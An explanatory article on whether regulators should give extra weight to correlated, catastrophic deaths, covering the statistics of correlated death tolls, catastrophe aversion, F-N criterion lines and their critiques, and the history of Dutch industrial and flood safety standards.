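# Should risk regulation weigh correlated catastrophic deaths more heavily than independent ones?

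## What does it mean for deaths to be correlated?

Deaths from a hazard are correlated when one person's death goes with a higher chance that others die of it too, usually because a single event reaches all of them. Regulators who limit the harm from dangerous activities, such as making chemicals, running railways or storing water behind dams, often compare hazards by their expected deaths. This is the average number of people a hazard kills per year, calculated by multiplying each possible death toll by its yearly probability and adding the results. Two hazards can have the same expected deaths even if one kills people singly in unrelated accidents and the other kills no one for centuries and then thousands in an afternoon. Engineers and economists have argued since at least the 1970s about whether correlated deaths deserve extra weight. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence,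 because millions of people may rely on one system with one set of faults.

Suppose each of a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from some hazard each year. If the risks are independent, the yearly death toll roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare, unconnected events, with a mean of 1. About 37% of years have no deaths, 37% have one and 18% have two. The probability of ten or more deaths in a year is about 1 in 10 million.

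Suppose instead that all million people live below one dam, and that whatever kills one of them kills them all. Each person's risk is still one in a million, but in 999,999 years out of a million nobody dies, and in the remaining year all million die. Expected deaths are 1 per year in both cases. The variance, which is the mean squared distance of the yearly toll from its average, is about 1 for the independent risks and about 1,000,000 for the dam.

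### How much correlation it takes

Most hazards lie somewhere between those extremes. Statisticians place them with a correlation coefficient, r, which is 0 when two people's fates are independent and 1 when the two always live or die together. The variance of the death toll then has two parts. Each of the N people contributes p(1 − p), where p is the individual probability of death, and each pair of people adds 2r times that amount. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2008), in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, write the sum out in full; *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) has it in a tidier form:

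variance = N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

The bracket equals 1 when r is 0 and N when r is 1. For the million people, a correlation of only 0.001 makes the bracket 1 + 999,999 × 0.001, or about 1,001, so the variance is about a thousand times what it would be if the deaths were independent.

This is partly because a million people form about 500 billion pairs. A correlation of 0.001 is also large when p is tiny, because r is then roughly the chance that a second named person dies given that a first one has. That chance is one in a million under independence and about one in a thousand at r = 0.001.

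The correlation can differ from pair to pair. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a paper on false alarms, gives the formula for this case, which uses the average correlation in place of r. Suppose the million people live in 1,000 villages of 1,000, each below its own small dam, and each dam has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of bursting and drowning its village. Deaths are perfectly correlated within a village and uncorrelated between villages, so the average correlation over all pairs is about 0.001.

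The values of p and r don't fully determine how the death toll is distributed. Hisakado and colleagues compared several models with the same p and the same r and found their profiles "drastically different". One model, binomial plus, combines independent risks with a small extra chance that everybody dies. For the million people and r = 0.001, that extra chance is one in a billion. Another, the beta-binomial, lets everyone's risk rise and fall together from year to year, as the risk of dying from cold does with the severity of the winter. Here is what the different models imply for the same million people, with one expected death in each case.

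| Arrangement | Variance | Chance of any death in a year | Chance of 1,000 or more deaths | Chance that all die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 1 | 63% | practically nil | practically nil |
| 1,000 villages, 1,000 dams | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | practically nil |
| Binomial plus, r = 0.001 | 1,001 | 63% | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| Beta-binomial, r = 0.001 | 1,001 | 1 in 145 | 1 in 4,500 | practically nil |
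| One dam for everyone | 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

The villages, the binomial plus and the beta-binomial have almost the same variance. But the chance of a disaster with a thousand deaths ranges from one in a thousand to one in a billion across the three, and only the binomial plus has a real chance that everyone dies.

Bankers face the same problem with loans that default together. Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, proved that if an analyst knows only the probability that each borrower defaults, and treats the borrowers as interchangeable, the number of defaults can follow any distribution whose average matches that probability. Knowing the correlation as well can still leave a wide range. For 100 borrowers who each default with probability 1.7%, and a correlation of one sixth between every pair, the number of defaults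 a lender should expect not to exceed in 99 years out of 100 could be anything from 2 to 55. The same arithmetic applies to deaths. Each person's probability of dying and the correlation between deaths don't determine how many people could die in a bad year, so a safety analyst who wants to know that has to study what would cause the deaths.

### Individual risk and societal risk

Regulators therefore use more than one measure. Individual risk is the yearly probability that a hazard kills a particular person. *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter from TU Delft, calculates it as the yearly probability of an accident times the probability that the person dies if the accident happens. Societal risk, which the Dutch call group risk, is the yearly probability that a hazard kills a group of people in one event.

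The textbook uses a faulty car to show how little individual risk reveals about total deaths. The fault kills an owner with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year. If 1,000 people buy the car, the fault causes 0.01 deaths a year and hardly anyone notices. If 10 million people buy it, the fault causes 100 deaths a year, although each owner's risk is the same. Expected deaths reflect that difference. *Risk metrics*, a page from the Norwegian technical university NTNU, defines them for a workplace as the number of people times the individual risk. But expected deaths would be just as high if the 100 deaths came from a single crash every year, or if one crash every century killed 10,000 people. Only a measure of societal risk distinguishes those cases. A rule that limits individual risk alone would treat all five rows of the table above alike.

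### One average, three attitudes

The question for a regulator is whether, between two hazards that pose the same risk to each of the same people and have the same expected deaths, the one whose deaths are more tightly grouped is worse, and if so, by how much. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, trace a version of this question to the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues, who asked in 1984 how to weigh one accident that kills N people against N accidents that kill one person each. Real hazards seldom differ only in grouping, because large accidents often do other damage besides killing people, and their probabilities are harder to estimate. Those are reasons to count the other damage and estimate carefully, but anyone who wants to give grouped deaths extra weight as such has to defend it when only the grouping differs.

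The technical name for tighter grouping is a mean-preserving spread: a change that makes extreme death tolls more likely while expected deaths stay the same. Replacing one certain death with a coin toss between no deaths and two is a small example. Rheinberger and Treich call one distribution of deaths more catastrophic than another when it is a mean-preserving spread of the other. An equivalent test is that everyone for whom each further death matters at least as much as the one before would rank it as no better. They then define three attitudes:

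- Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less bunched death toll.
- Catastrophe neutrality is indifference between the two.
- Catastrophe acceptance is a preference for the more bunched one.

Their example is presidential travel. Political Wire's *Biden Finally Gets to Ride on Air Force One* (2021) reports that the US President and Vice President never fly together, for security reasons. Suppose that any flight has a 1% chance of crashing and killing everyone aboard, which is far too high but keeps the numbers readable. If the two leaders share a plane, there is a 1% chance that both die and a 99% chance that neither does. If they take separate planes, the chance that both die falls to 0.01%, but the chance that exactly one dies rises from zero to 1.98%, and the chance that both live falls to 98.01%. Expected deaths are 0.02 either way. A catastrophe-averse planner books two planes,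 a catastrophe-accepting planner books one, and a neutral planner has no preference.

Most people would book two flights, but in 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, described a case that favors flying together. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. If each person takes a different aircraft, exactly one will die. If they fly together, there is a one-in-four chance that all die, and otherwise all live. Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade them to fly together, because if they died, hardly anyone would be left to mourn.

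Both stories involve more than the number of deaths, because flying on two planes protects the chain of command and flying on one spares a family its grief. Rheinberger and Treich's definition depends only on the number of deaths, not on who dies. The stories illustrate the choice, but they are poor evidence about which attitude to numbers of deaths is right.

*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) extends the decision analyst Ralph Keeney's 1980 theorem on the conflict between avoiding catastrophes and sharing risk equally. It proves that when only two people are at risk, any increase in the correlation between their risks makes the death toll more catastrophic. This result does not carry over to larger groups, where a larger variance does not guarantee a mean-preserving spread. In the table, the binomial plus has a slightly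 larger variance than the villages. Yet a regulator who minds every death in a year after the first will rank the villages as worse, because deaths there always come by the thousand, while a regulator who minds only the deaths after the ten-thousandth will rank the binomial plus as worse. Both regulators are catastrophe averse by the definition, so catastrophe aversion alone does not settle which of two hazards is worse. The regulator also has to decide how quickly the weight should grow with the size of the accident.

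### How to draw an F-N curve

Engineers plot societal risk on an F-N curve, which shows the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* draws the curve for an imaginary installation with two accident scenarios. The first kills 10 people and has a probability of 0.01 per year, and the second kills 100 and has a probability of 0.001 per year. Adding a smaller and a larger accident gives four scenarios.

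| Deaths in the accident | Frequency per year | F: frequency of accidents at least this deadly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1111 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last column is a running total of the frequencies, starting with the deadliest accident and working up the table. The graph descends in steps. F is 0.0111 for every N from 2 to 10, 0.0011 for every N from 11 to 100, and so on. Both scales are logarithmic so that the frequent small accidents and the rare large ones fit legibly on one page.

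Each scenario contributes 0.1 expected deaths a year, 0.4 in all. Summing F over every value of N gives the same figure: 0.1111 once, 0.0111 nine times, 0.0011 ninety times and 0.0001 nine hundred times, which is 0.1111 + 0.0999 + 0.099 + 0.09 = 0.4. The totals match because an accident that kills 100 people is counted in F at every N from 1 to 100, so it enters the sum 100 times. Expected deaths are therefore the area under the curve on linear scales, but that area can't be judged by eye when the curve is drawn on logarithmic scales.

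Definitions of F differ slightly. The glossary of the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* defines F as the frequency of accidents with more than N deaths, while others use N or more. Under the Danish definition, the curve steps down one death earlier, and the sum of F has to start from N = 0.

Where fatal accidents are common, analysts can count them. *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, based its curves on records of rail, road and air accidents between 1967 and 2001. There is no such record for an accident that might happen once in 10,000 years, so the right-hand end of the curve, which covers the accidents with the most deaths, rests on a model. The argument about whether to give deaths extra weight concerns these same accidents.

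For the million people in the opening example, independent risks produce a curve on this graph that starts at 0.63 for one or more deaths, falls to 0.08 for three or more, and reaches about 1 in 10 million for ten or more. If one dam threatens everyone, the line is flat at one in a million from one death to a million. The two lines cross between nine and ten deaths, and the values of F along each add up to 1. Which hazard a regulator rejects then depends on the position and slope of the criterion line, the limit the regulator draws on the same graph.

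## How does a line on an F-N graph give extra weight to large accidents?

A criterion line gives extra weight to large accidents when the permitted frequency falls faster than the number of deaths rises. In the usual formula, which TU Delft sets out, a hazard passes if its F-N curve satisfies

F(n) ≤ C / n^a

for every number of deaths n. The base point C is the limit for accidents that kill one or more people. The exponent a is the steepness of the line, or aversion exponent. On logarithmic scales the line is straight, and each tenfold rise in deaths divides the limit by 10 to the power a.

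The table compares two lines that both start at C = 0.001 per year. Its last two columns show the expected deaths from a hazard that causes accidents of only one size, as often as the line permits.

| Deaths | Limit per year, a = 1 | Limit per year, a = 2 | Expected deaths at the limit, a = 1 | Expected deaths at the limit, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
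| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

Engineers call a line with a = 1 risk neutral, because it permits the same expected deaths at every accident size. With a = 2, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times as rare, so the permitted expected deaths fall as accidents get larger.

A million people might face either independent risks or one dam above them all, with one expected death a year in both cases. If C is 2 and a is 1, both hazards meet the limit. If a is 2, the independent risks still meet it, but the dam exceeds it at every death toll above 1,414. At a million deaths, the dam's frequency is 500,000 times the limit.

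Regulators can also add cut-offs. A vertical cut-off ends the line at some number of deaths, and any hazard that could kill more people than that fails, however rare the accident. A horizontal cut-off keeps the frequency limit the same over a range of death tolls.

Lines steeper than the neutral one go back at least to 1967, when the engineer F. R. Farmer wrote about where to build nuclear power stations. His diagram plots the size of a radioactive release against how rarely it happens. *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion* (Momal, 2014) describes two versions. In the first, the expected release is the same all along the line. In the second, which Farmer proposed for use, a release ten times as large has to be about 30 times as rare, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.5.

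The exponent also works as a weight. Multiplying both sides of the formula by n^a shows that a hazard with only one size of accident meets the criterion if F × n^a is at most C. An accident with n deaths therefore counts as n^a, and each death in it as n^(a − 1). In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj, an engineering consultant, converts these weights into money, starting from 7 million Swiss francs for a person who dies alone. With a = 2, an accident that kills 1,000 people costs 7 trillion francs, and with a = 3 it costs 7,000 trillion, while the whole world produces less than 100 trillion a year. Høj thinks analysts should estimate the indirect harm of large accidents instead. The sums are less absurd once they are multiplied by the accident's frequency. At one accident in a billion years, 7 trillion francs becomes an expected cost of 7,000 francs a year, compared with 7 francs under neutral weights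 (a = 1).

### Expected deaths along a line

Most hazards can cause accidents of many sizes. Because expected deaths are the sum of F over every value of n, a hazard whose curve follows the line exactly, up to a largest possible accident of M deaths, has expected deaths of

C × (1 + 1/2^a + 1/3^a + … + 1/M^a)

With a = 1, the sum in brackets is 2.9 if the largest accident kills 10 people, 5.2 if it kills 100 and 7.5 if it kills 1,000, and it grows without limit as the largest accident gets larger. With a = 2, the sum is 1.55, 1.63 and 1.64 for the same three sizes, and it never goes above 1.65.

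So the "neutral" line is neutral only between hazards that each have one size of accident. On Høj's line with C = 0.01 and a = 1, every such hazard that just meets the line has 0.01 expected deaths a year, but a hazard that follows the line up to 1,000 deaths has 0.075, or 7.5 times as many. With a = 2, a hazard that follows the line up to 1,000 deaths has about 1,600 times the expected deaths of one that meets it only at 1,000 deaths.

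A steeper line mostly reduces expected deaths in large accidents. If C is 0.001 and the largest accident kills 1,000, raising a from 1 to 2 cuts expected deaths from a hazard on the line from 0.0075 to 0.0016 a year, a factor of less than five. Expected deaths in accidents that kill more than 100 fall from 0.0033 to about 0.00002 a year, a factor of about 175.

### How far regulators' lines differ

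Regulators agree much less about societal risk than about individual risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that thresholds for accidents with 1,000 deaths range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. The figures come from *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a review that Sandia National Laboratories wrote for the Federal Railroad Administration, the US railroad regulator. Sandia recommended two lines for trains carrying natural gas, both with a = 1. Risks above 0.001/N are unacceptable, risks below 0.00001/N are acceptable, and for risks in between, the operator has to show that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). For 1,000 deaths, the two thresholds are one in a million and one in 100 million.

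Lewis (2007), in *Risk Criteria*, compared the upper lines set by regulators of major hazards and found that they span a factor of more than 100. The lines that oil, gas and chemical companies had drawn for themselves varied about as widely. In his example of how a company might draw its line, managers believe the company could not survive accidents with 10 or more deaths more often than once in 10 years, or accidents with 100 or more deaths more often than once in 300 years. A straight line through those two points has a steepness of about 1.5. That steepness comes from a judgment about what would ruin the company, without any judgment about how bad the deaths are.

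The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) cover 360 dams and dikes in the western United States. For each one, the Bureau's analysts list the ways it could fail and add up the expected deaths from all of them. Any fixed limit on that total plots as a line with a = 1 on a chart of probability against deaths.

The US Army Corps of Engineers closely scrutinizes a levee before deciding that its risk is tolerable if failure would kill 1,000 or more people on average and has a yearly probability of one in a million or less (USACE 2019). Its stated reason is that engineers have no reliable way to estimate probabilities that low, so this caution doesn't depend on giving grouped deaths extra weight.

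### A verdict that rests on one point

Evans and Verlander (1997) complained in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that comparing a curve with a line depends only on the point where the curve rises furthest above the line or comes closest to it. Evans and Høj (2023) set out the argument in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*. They divide F(n) by the limit at every n and call the largest ratio v. A hazard passes if v is no more than 1, and a regulator who uses the line to choose between hazards picks the one with the smallest v. Decision theorists call this a minimax rule because it minimizes a maximum.

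For example, suppose two hazards are judged against the line 0.001/n², which Dutch regulators use for industrial sites. Per 10 million years, hazard X causes an average of 80 accidents that kill 10 people and 0.9 that kill 100. Hazard Y causes only accidents that kill 100, with an average of 1.1 over the same period. The table also counts everything per 10 million years.

| Per 10 million years | Limit | Hazard X | Hazard Y |
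|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents with 10 or more deaths | 100 | 80.9 | 1.1 |
| Accidents with 100 or more deaths | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Verdict | | Passes | Fails |
| Expected deaths | | 890 | 110 |
| Sum of frequency × n² | | 17,000 | 11,000 |

X passes and Y fails, although X has about eight times Y's expected deaths. Only extreme catastrophe aversion can justify that result. X causes 80 more accidents that kill 10 people each than Y does, while Y causes 0.2 more accidents that kill 100. So Y is worse only for someone who would rather have 400 accidents that kill 10 people each than one that kills 100. That preference requires weighting each accident by its number of deaths raised to a power above about 2.6. The line's own exponent is 2, and at that exponent X is still the worse hazard.

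The test can't measure the eightfold difference in deaths. That difference is large, whereas the gap between 0.9 and 1.1 is the kind of near miss that any limit produces.

Evans and Verlander's more serious criticism was that F-N lines give inconsistent judgments. If two systems are each just tolerable, the two together should also be just tolerable when judged against the sum of their limits. Evans and Høj give a counterexample in which each system has a limit of 1/n. System 1 has 0.1 accidents a year with 10 deaths each, and system 2 has 0.01 accidents a year with 100 deaths each. Each is just tolerable, with v = 1. The joint limit is 2/n and the joint frequency of accidents with ten or more deaths is 0.11, so v is 0.11 × 10 / 2 = 0.55. The combined system appears to be well within its limit, though neither system has changed.

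An operator could exploit this by describing two plants as one. If both frequencies were 50% higher, each plant would fail the test on its own with v = 1.5, but together they would pass with v = 0.825.

### Adding up the harm instead

Evans and Verlander's alternative was to minimize expected disutility, where disutility is a number for how bad an accident is. The usual choice, which Rheinberger and Treich also describe, is n^g, so the total is

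sum over n of f(n) × n^g

where f(n) is the yearly frequency of accidents with exactly n deaths. The regulator picks the exponent g and sets a limit on the total. If g is 1, the total is just expected deaths, and if g is above 1, the rule is catastrophe averse. Every accident counts, so X scores worse than Y unless g is above 2.6. The totals of separate systems also add up, and two systems that are each at their limit are together exactly at the sum of the limits.

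A line with a = 2 is a poor substitute for a disutility limit with g = 2, because hazards with very different total disutility can pass it. A hazard that can only kill 1,000 people at once, and just touches the line, has a total disutility of C. A hazard that follows the line all the way from one death to 1,000 has a total of about 13 C.

Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, found that the one-exponent formula has another weakness because it ignores how uncertain the frequencies are. Suppose one analyst is sure that an accident happens once in a million years at each site. Another thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it happens once in 100,000 years, and that otherwise it can't happen. The average frequency is the same, so the formula gives both the same score. But if 1,000 sites share the design, the chance of two or more accidents in 50 years is 0.12% according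 to the first analyst and 0.9% according to the second. Uncertainty about the frequency makes the accidents correlated, because if the design is bad at one site it is bad at all of them. Bedford proposes a formula with two parameters, one for aversion to large accidents and one for aversion to uncertainty about accident frequency.

For rare events that uncertainty is large. Rheinberger and Treich report that Bedford also objects to using observed frequencies as the probabilities of very large accidents. The Bureau of Reclamation bases its usual estimates of flood deaths on roughly 60 past cases, none of which involved the sudden flooding of a very large city. Suppose an analyst adds to hazard X a scenario in which 10,000 people die once in 10 billion years. No record could confirm or refute that frequency, but with g = 2 adding the scenario multiplies X's total by about seven.

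However, this isn't a point in favor of lines, because the same guess would also change X from a pass to a fail under the line 0.001/n², which sets a limit of one in 100 billion at 10,000 deaths.

### Lines as a screen

The case for lines is more practical, since they are simple and anyone can see on the graph which accidents are the problem. Lewis says lines show how the frequency of accidents relates to their size, which a single total hides, but he also found that people without training struggle to read a cumulative curve. He thought a cap on expected deaths had little to offer and knew of no organization that had one.

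Regulators can also use F-N lines to screen options rather than rank hazards. According to Rheinberger and Treich, regulators who use the lines first discard the options that fail and then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. Rheinberger and Treich still object that such limits are "not well grounded theoretically". This matters for hazards X and Y because, if failing means rejection, the regulator discards Y before comparing it with X.

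The line does less damage if crossing it only leads to a closer look. Lewis suggests that a company can treat its line as a reporting line, above which senior managers have to decide. The Bureau of Reclamation considers both its estimates and its guidelines inexact, so being above the guideline isn't enough to justify work on a dam. Used this way, the line only requires Y's owner to do a study. X is the bigger problem, because it passes without being studied. A second check on expected deaths, set for instance at 500 per 10 million years, would catch it.

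### One limit for each installation

Neither a line nor a disutility limit controls total risk if the regulator applies it to one installation at a time. If each of the Bureau's 360 dams and dikes had a one-in-10,000 chance of failing each year, independently of the others, one would fail about every 28 years. The Bureau assigns risk to individual facilities and does not add up the risk from all the dams on two forks of a river, or the risk to a city where the forks meet. A city below ten dams that each just meet the limit faces ten times the risk that the limit appears to allow.

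The choice of unit can also change whether a route passes. The usual Dutch method for transport calculates risk per kilometer. Sandia advised against this for American railroads because a long route could pass and a short one fail when both have the same expected deaths. It recommended one limit for the whole route. That removes the advantage of length, but a country with twice as many routes is still allowed twice the risk.

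The alternative is to start from a total limit and divide it. Lewis's imaginary company has 30 facilities and gives each a thirtieth of the company's limit, so a single facility may have an accident with ten or more deaths only once in 300 years. TU Delft reproduces a more elaborate rule, from a Dutch advisory committee on flood defenses, that starts with a limit for the whole country. The rule caps the average yearly death toll plus three times its standard deviation (the square root of the variance). For hazardous industrial sites, the cap works out to 3 deaths.

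When accidents are rare, the standard deviation is much larger than the average, so the average can be ignored. A site that kills n people with yearly probability p has a standard deviation of about n√p. For 1,000 independent sites, the combined standard deviation is about 32 times as large, because it grows with the square root of the number of sites. The rule then becomes 3 × 32 × n√p ≤ 3, which gives p ≤ 0.001/n². The exponent is 2 because p is under a square root, and the constant is 0.001 because there are 1,000 sites.

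If the country goes from 1,000 sites to 4,000 and keeps the same line, the national standard deviation can double without any site breaking its limit. To prevent this, the regulator would have to lower the line to 0.00025/n² for every site, including those already running. The derivation also assumes that the sites fail independently. If one shared fault made all 1,000 original sites fail together, their standard deviations would add up, and the line would have to be 0.000001/n², a thousand times stricter than the original.

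## How have Dutch regulators treated accidents with many deaths?

For decades, Dutch authorities gave large accidents extra weight by comparing the risk at each hazardous industrial site with a guideline of at most 0.001/n² accidents a year that kill n or more people, starting at ten deaths. A fireworks depot explosion in Enschede killed 22 people in May 2000. Under this guideline, a site could have an accident that deadly about once in 484,000 years. But the guideline never became a legal limit, Dutch flood protection didn't use it, and national rules stopped requiring the comparison in January 2024.

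### From gas tankers to filling stations

The policy grew out of arguments in the 1970s about dangerous industries in a small, crowded country. A 1975 plan to bring tankers of liquefied natural gas into Rotterdam harbor set off a heated debate. According to *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, people imagined gas clouds exploding with the power of an atomic bomb, which created a demand for numerical estimates of the risk. Explosions at chemical plants in Flixborough, England, in 1974 and Beek, the Netherlands, in 1975 had also done far more damage than experts expected.

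In the COVO study (1982), the consultants Cremer and Warner calculated the risk that chemical plants near Rotterdam posed to local residents. In 1983, the research organization TNO published a study of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), a car fuel. The worst accident it considered was a heated LPG tank bursting, followed by a fireball. TNO estimated expected deaths, individual risk and group risk, but did not judge whether the risks were acceptable.

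Experts from ministries, research institutes and industry then collected the methods in handbooks known as the "coloured books". The Yellow Book (1979) covers how gases spread, burn and explode. The Red Book (1988) covers how often equipment fails, and the Green Book (1989) covers how likely exposed people are to die. The Purple Book (1999) specifies which installations to include and how to do the calculation.

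Data on equipment failures were scarce, so analysts relied on expert judgment, and different teams' risk calculations varied by orders of magnitude. One team could put a site well below the line while another put the same site well above it. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues explain in *New safety standards for coastal flood defences in the Netherlands* that the government therefore prescribed a single model that left analysts little freedom. This made results for different sites comparable, but any error in the model now affected all of them.

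The government first drew up the line 0.001/n² for LPG filling stations. Jongejan (2008) recounts in *How safe is safe enough?*, a doctoral thesis on Dutch industrial and flood safety, that it later applied the same line to every site covered by the European Union's Seveso rules on major accident hazards, including refineries and large chemical plants. A former senior official told him this was because politicians thought they couldn't adopt a less strict line than the one for filling stations. Schiphol airport, however, was allowed to exceed the line because compliance would have cost too much.

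### Why a square?

*The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, the longer version of the paper by Jonkman and colleagues, gives the public's aversion to accidents with many deaths as the reason for the exponent of 2. It cites surveys in which a hazard's potential for catastrophe helps explain how risky people think it is. That is a reason for an exponent above 1, but it doesn't explain why the exponent is 2 rather than 1.3 or 1.8. Jongejan reports that exponents in different countries typically lie between 1 and 2, so the Dutch line is at the steep end.

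TU Delft's derivation from a national cap on the average death toll plus three standard deviations gives an exponent of exactly 2. But Jongejan traces this type of cap to a 1995 proposal by the Delft engineer Han Vrijling and colleagues, when the square was already part of Dutch policy. The derivation can therefore justify the exponent, but it can't explain why regulators first chose it. The square seems to have been a round number that reflected a general attitude toward accidents with many deaths.

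The rule that Vrijling and colleagues proposed has a judgment of its own built in. In its general form it reads

E(N) + kσ < 100β

where E(N) is expected deaths per year, σ is the standard deviation of the yearly death toll, and k is a constant, such as 3. The policy factor β ranges from 10 for risks that people choose freely and benefit from, such as mountaineering, to 0.01 for risks that others impose on them, such as a nearby factory. The cap therefore ranges from 1,000 deaths to one. Vrijling and colleagues based the factor on accident statistics, on the assumption that past accident rates show what balance between safety and other interests people accept. Jongejan calls this assumption controversial, since it treats what is as what ought to be, though he thinks it useful for spotting hazards that are unusually dangerous.

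### A value that authorities could exceed

The limit on individual risk is much firmer. The External Safety Decree of 2004 made a limit of one in a million per year legally binding. Authorities had to refuse a permit if it would expose hospitals, schools or groups of houses to a higher risk. Jongejan traces the number to a cancer study in which researchers needed a figure for negligible risk. It is roughly 1% of the yearly death rate in the age group least likely to die. However, *Coping rationally with risks*, a report from RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, found that at least 37,000 residents faced a risk above the limit from hazardous substances, 14,000 of them near LPG stations.

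For group risk, the line was only an "orientation value". An authority could approve a plant or a housing project that exceeded it, but had to give good reasons. It also had to justify any increase in group risk below the line, and courts gradually worked out what counted as a sufficient justification. Jongejan notes that this duty to justify increases was often stricter than the line itself. If a site's group risk doubled from 1% to 2% of the line, the authority still had to explain why it allowed the increase.

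*Groepsrisico chemie sterk afgenomen*, a study by the Ministerie van VROM, then the housing and environment ministry, found that group risk from large chemical sites had fallen sharply even though the orientation value had no legal force. The fall alone doesn't show that the orientation value caused it.

The decree set no limit on expected deaths, the first of TNO's measures, so a site like hazard X could still pass if it met the individual limit.

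A policy paper in Tweede Kamer (1996), the records of the lower house of parliament, set a separate orientation value for transport. For ten deaths, it was 1 in 10,000 a year per kilometer of route. This corresponds to 0.01/n² for n deaths, ten times the value for a site. Jongejan shows that a limit for each kilometer can reject the route with less total risk. Suppose every kilometer of a 25-kilometer route just meets the value. On another route of the same length, one kilometer has five times the risk allowed and the rest have very little. The first route passes and the second fails, although the first has about five times as much risk in total.

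Sometimes the government paid to remove a risk. It gave the chemical company Akzo Nobel 65 million euros to move its chlorine production, after which regular transport of chlorine by rail ended in 2006.

### Floods that come together

Dutch flood policy took a different approach. After a storm in 1953 flooded the southwest and killed 1,835 people, the government set up the Delta Committee to plan better defenses. Its mathematician, David van Dantzig, looked for the dike height that minimized the cost of building plus the expected losses from future floods. In central Holland, the dikes have to withstand water levels that occur about once in 10,000 years. Later cost-benefit analyses gave every death the same monetary value, which amounts to an exponent of 1.

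So the Dutch government weighed 100 deaths from an explosion much more heavily than 100 deaths from a flood. Jongejan points out that if one death counts as 1 million euros, 100 deaths count as 100 million euros under equal weights but as 10 billion if the number of deaths is squared, and that deaths could then dominate the calculation for the dikes.

Jonkman and colleagues made rough estimates of group risk for each dike ring, an area protected by a closed system of dikes or high ground. Their estimate was highest for IJsselmonde, an island south of Rotterdam, where they expected a flood about once in 4,000 years, with an average of 1,341 deaths per flood. The F-N curve for IJsselmonde just touches the line 150/n², which is 150,000 times as high as the line for an industrial site, though the two aren't directly comparable because a dike ring holds far more people than the surroundings of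 a typical factory. With an exponent of 1 instead of 2, the same eight dike rings ranked highest, in a slightly different order.

Whether dike rings flood separately or together makes a large difference. In 1953 the dikes broke in about 140 places, in about ten of today's dike rings. Suppose that ten dike rings each have a one-in-10,000 chance of flooding in a year, and that a flood in any one of them kills 1,000 people. The table compares the outcomes if they never flood in the same year and if they always flood together.

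| | Ten rings flood separately | Ten rings flood together |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of floods | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years |
| Deaths in each flood | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 1 |
| Average plus three standard deviations | 96 | 301 |
| Lowest line C/n² that the curve stays under | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |

Expected deaths are the same whether the dike rings flood separately or together, and floods are rarer when the rings flood together. But under Vrijling's rule with a cap of 100 deaths, the separate floods pass, while the joint flood is three times over the limit. Under a line with an exponent of 2, the joint flood is ten times as bad as the separate floods. Flooding together therefore raises the national risk only if large death tolls are given extra weight.

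Jonkman and colleagues estimated this effect for the real dike rings by dividing the country into five water systems and assuming that all the rings in a system flood together. This considerably raised the estimated deaths in the largest floods. For floods that kill more than 500 people, most of the national risk came from the lower reaches of the rivers, where storm surges and high river water both threaten the dikes. Assuming that whole systems flood together is conservative, since a storm rarely breaches every ring in a system.

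Dutch flood policy still had no criterion for group risk in 2008, so Vrijling's rule was a proposal, not a flood standard. The standards in force since January 2017 set a maximum probability of flooding for each stretch of dike. They aim to reduce everyone's individual risk from floods to 1 in 100,000 a year by 2050, ten times the level an official committee proposed in 2008. Cost-benefit analysis, group risk (the prospect of many deaths in one flood) or possible damage to vital infrastructure can justify a stricter standard, but there is no limit on the F-N curve for floods.

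### Do the rules pass a cost-benefit test?

Jongejan judged both policies by social cost-benefit analysis, which counts a change as an improvement if its total benefits exceed its total costs. He found a reason to limit group risk in how people who are not in danger feel about the deaths of others. Even if a plant's owner and its neighbors could agree on how much safety to buy, they would ignore the rest of the country, which also cares whether the neighbors die. Without a rule, large accidents would then be too frequent.

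He had no way of measuring how strict the rule should be, so he looked at how the government had arrived at it. He concluded that the criteria had "at least contributed to an efficient allocation of resources", because officials had weighed the costs of reducing risk, most of which the state would pay, and because Dutch politics tends to work by consensus. This evidence is weak, and he himself called it circumstantial. His account of how a line for filling stations came to cover refineries also suggests that nobody weighed the costs for most sites.

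Jongejan objected mainly to using one line everywhere. If safety is cheap at one plant and expensive at another, a cost-benefit analyst would demand more of the first. He argued that fairness was no reason to give both the same line, because the individual limit is meant to ensure fairness to individuals, while group-risk rules are about efficiency. He suggested dividing a national line among sites or routes according to the amount of hazardous material they handle. In his example, the national line for road transport is 1.5/n², and a route that carries 36% of the material gets 0.54/n². He admitted that this was a crude stand-in for the cost of reducing risk, meant mainly to start a discussion.

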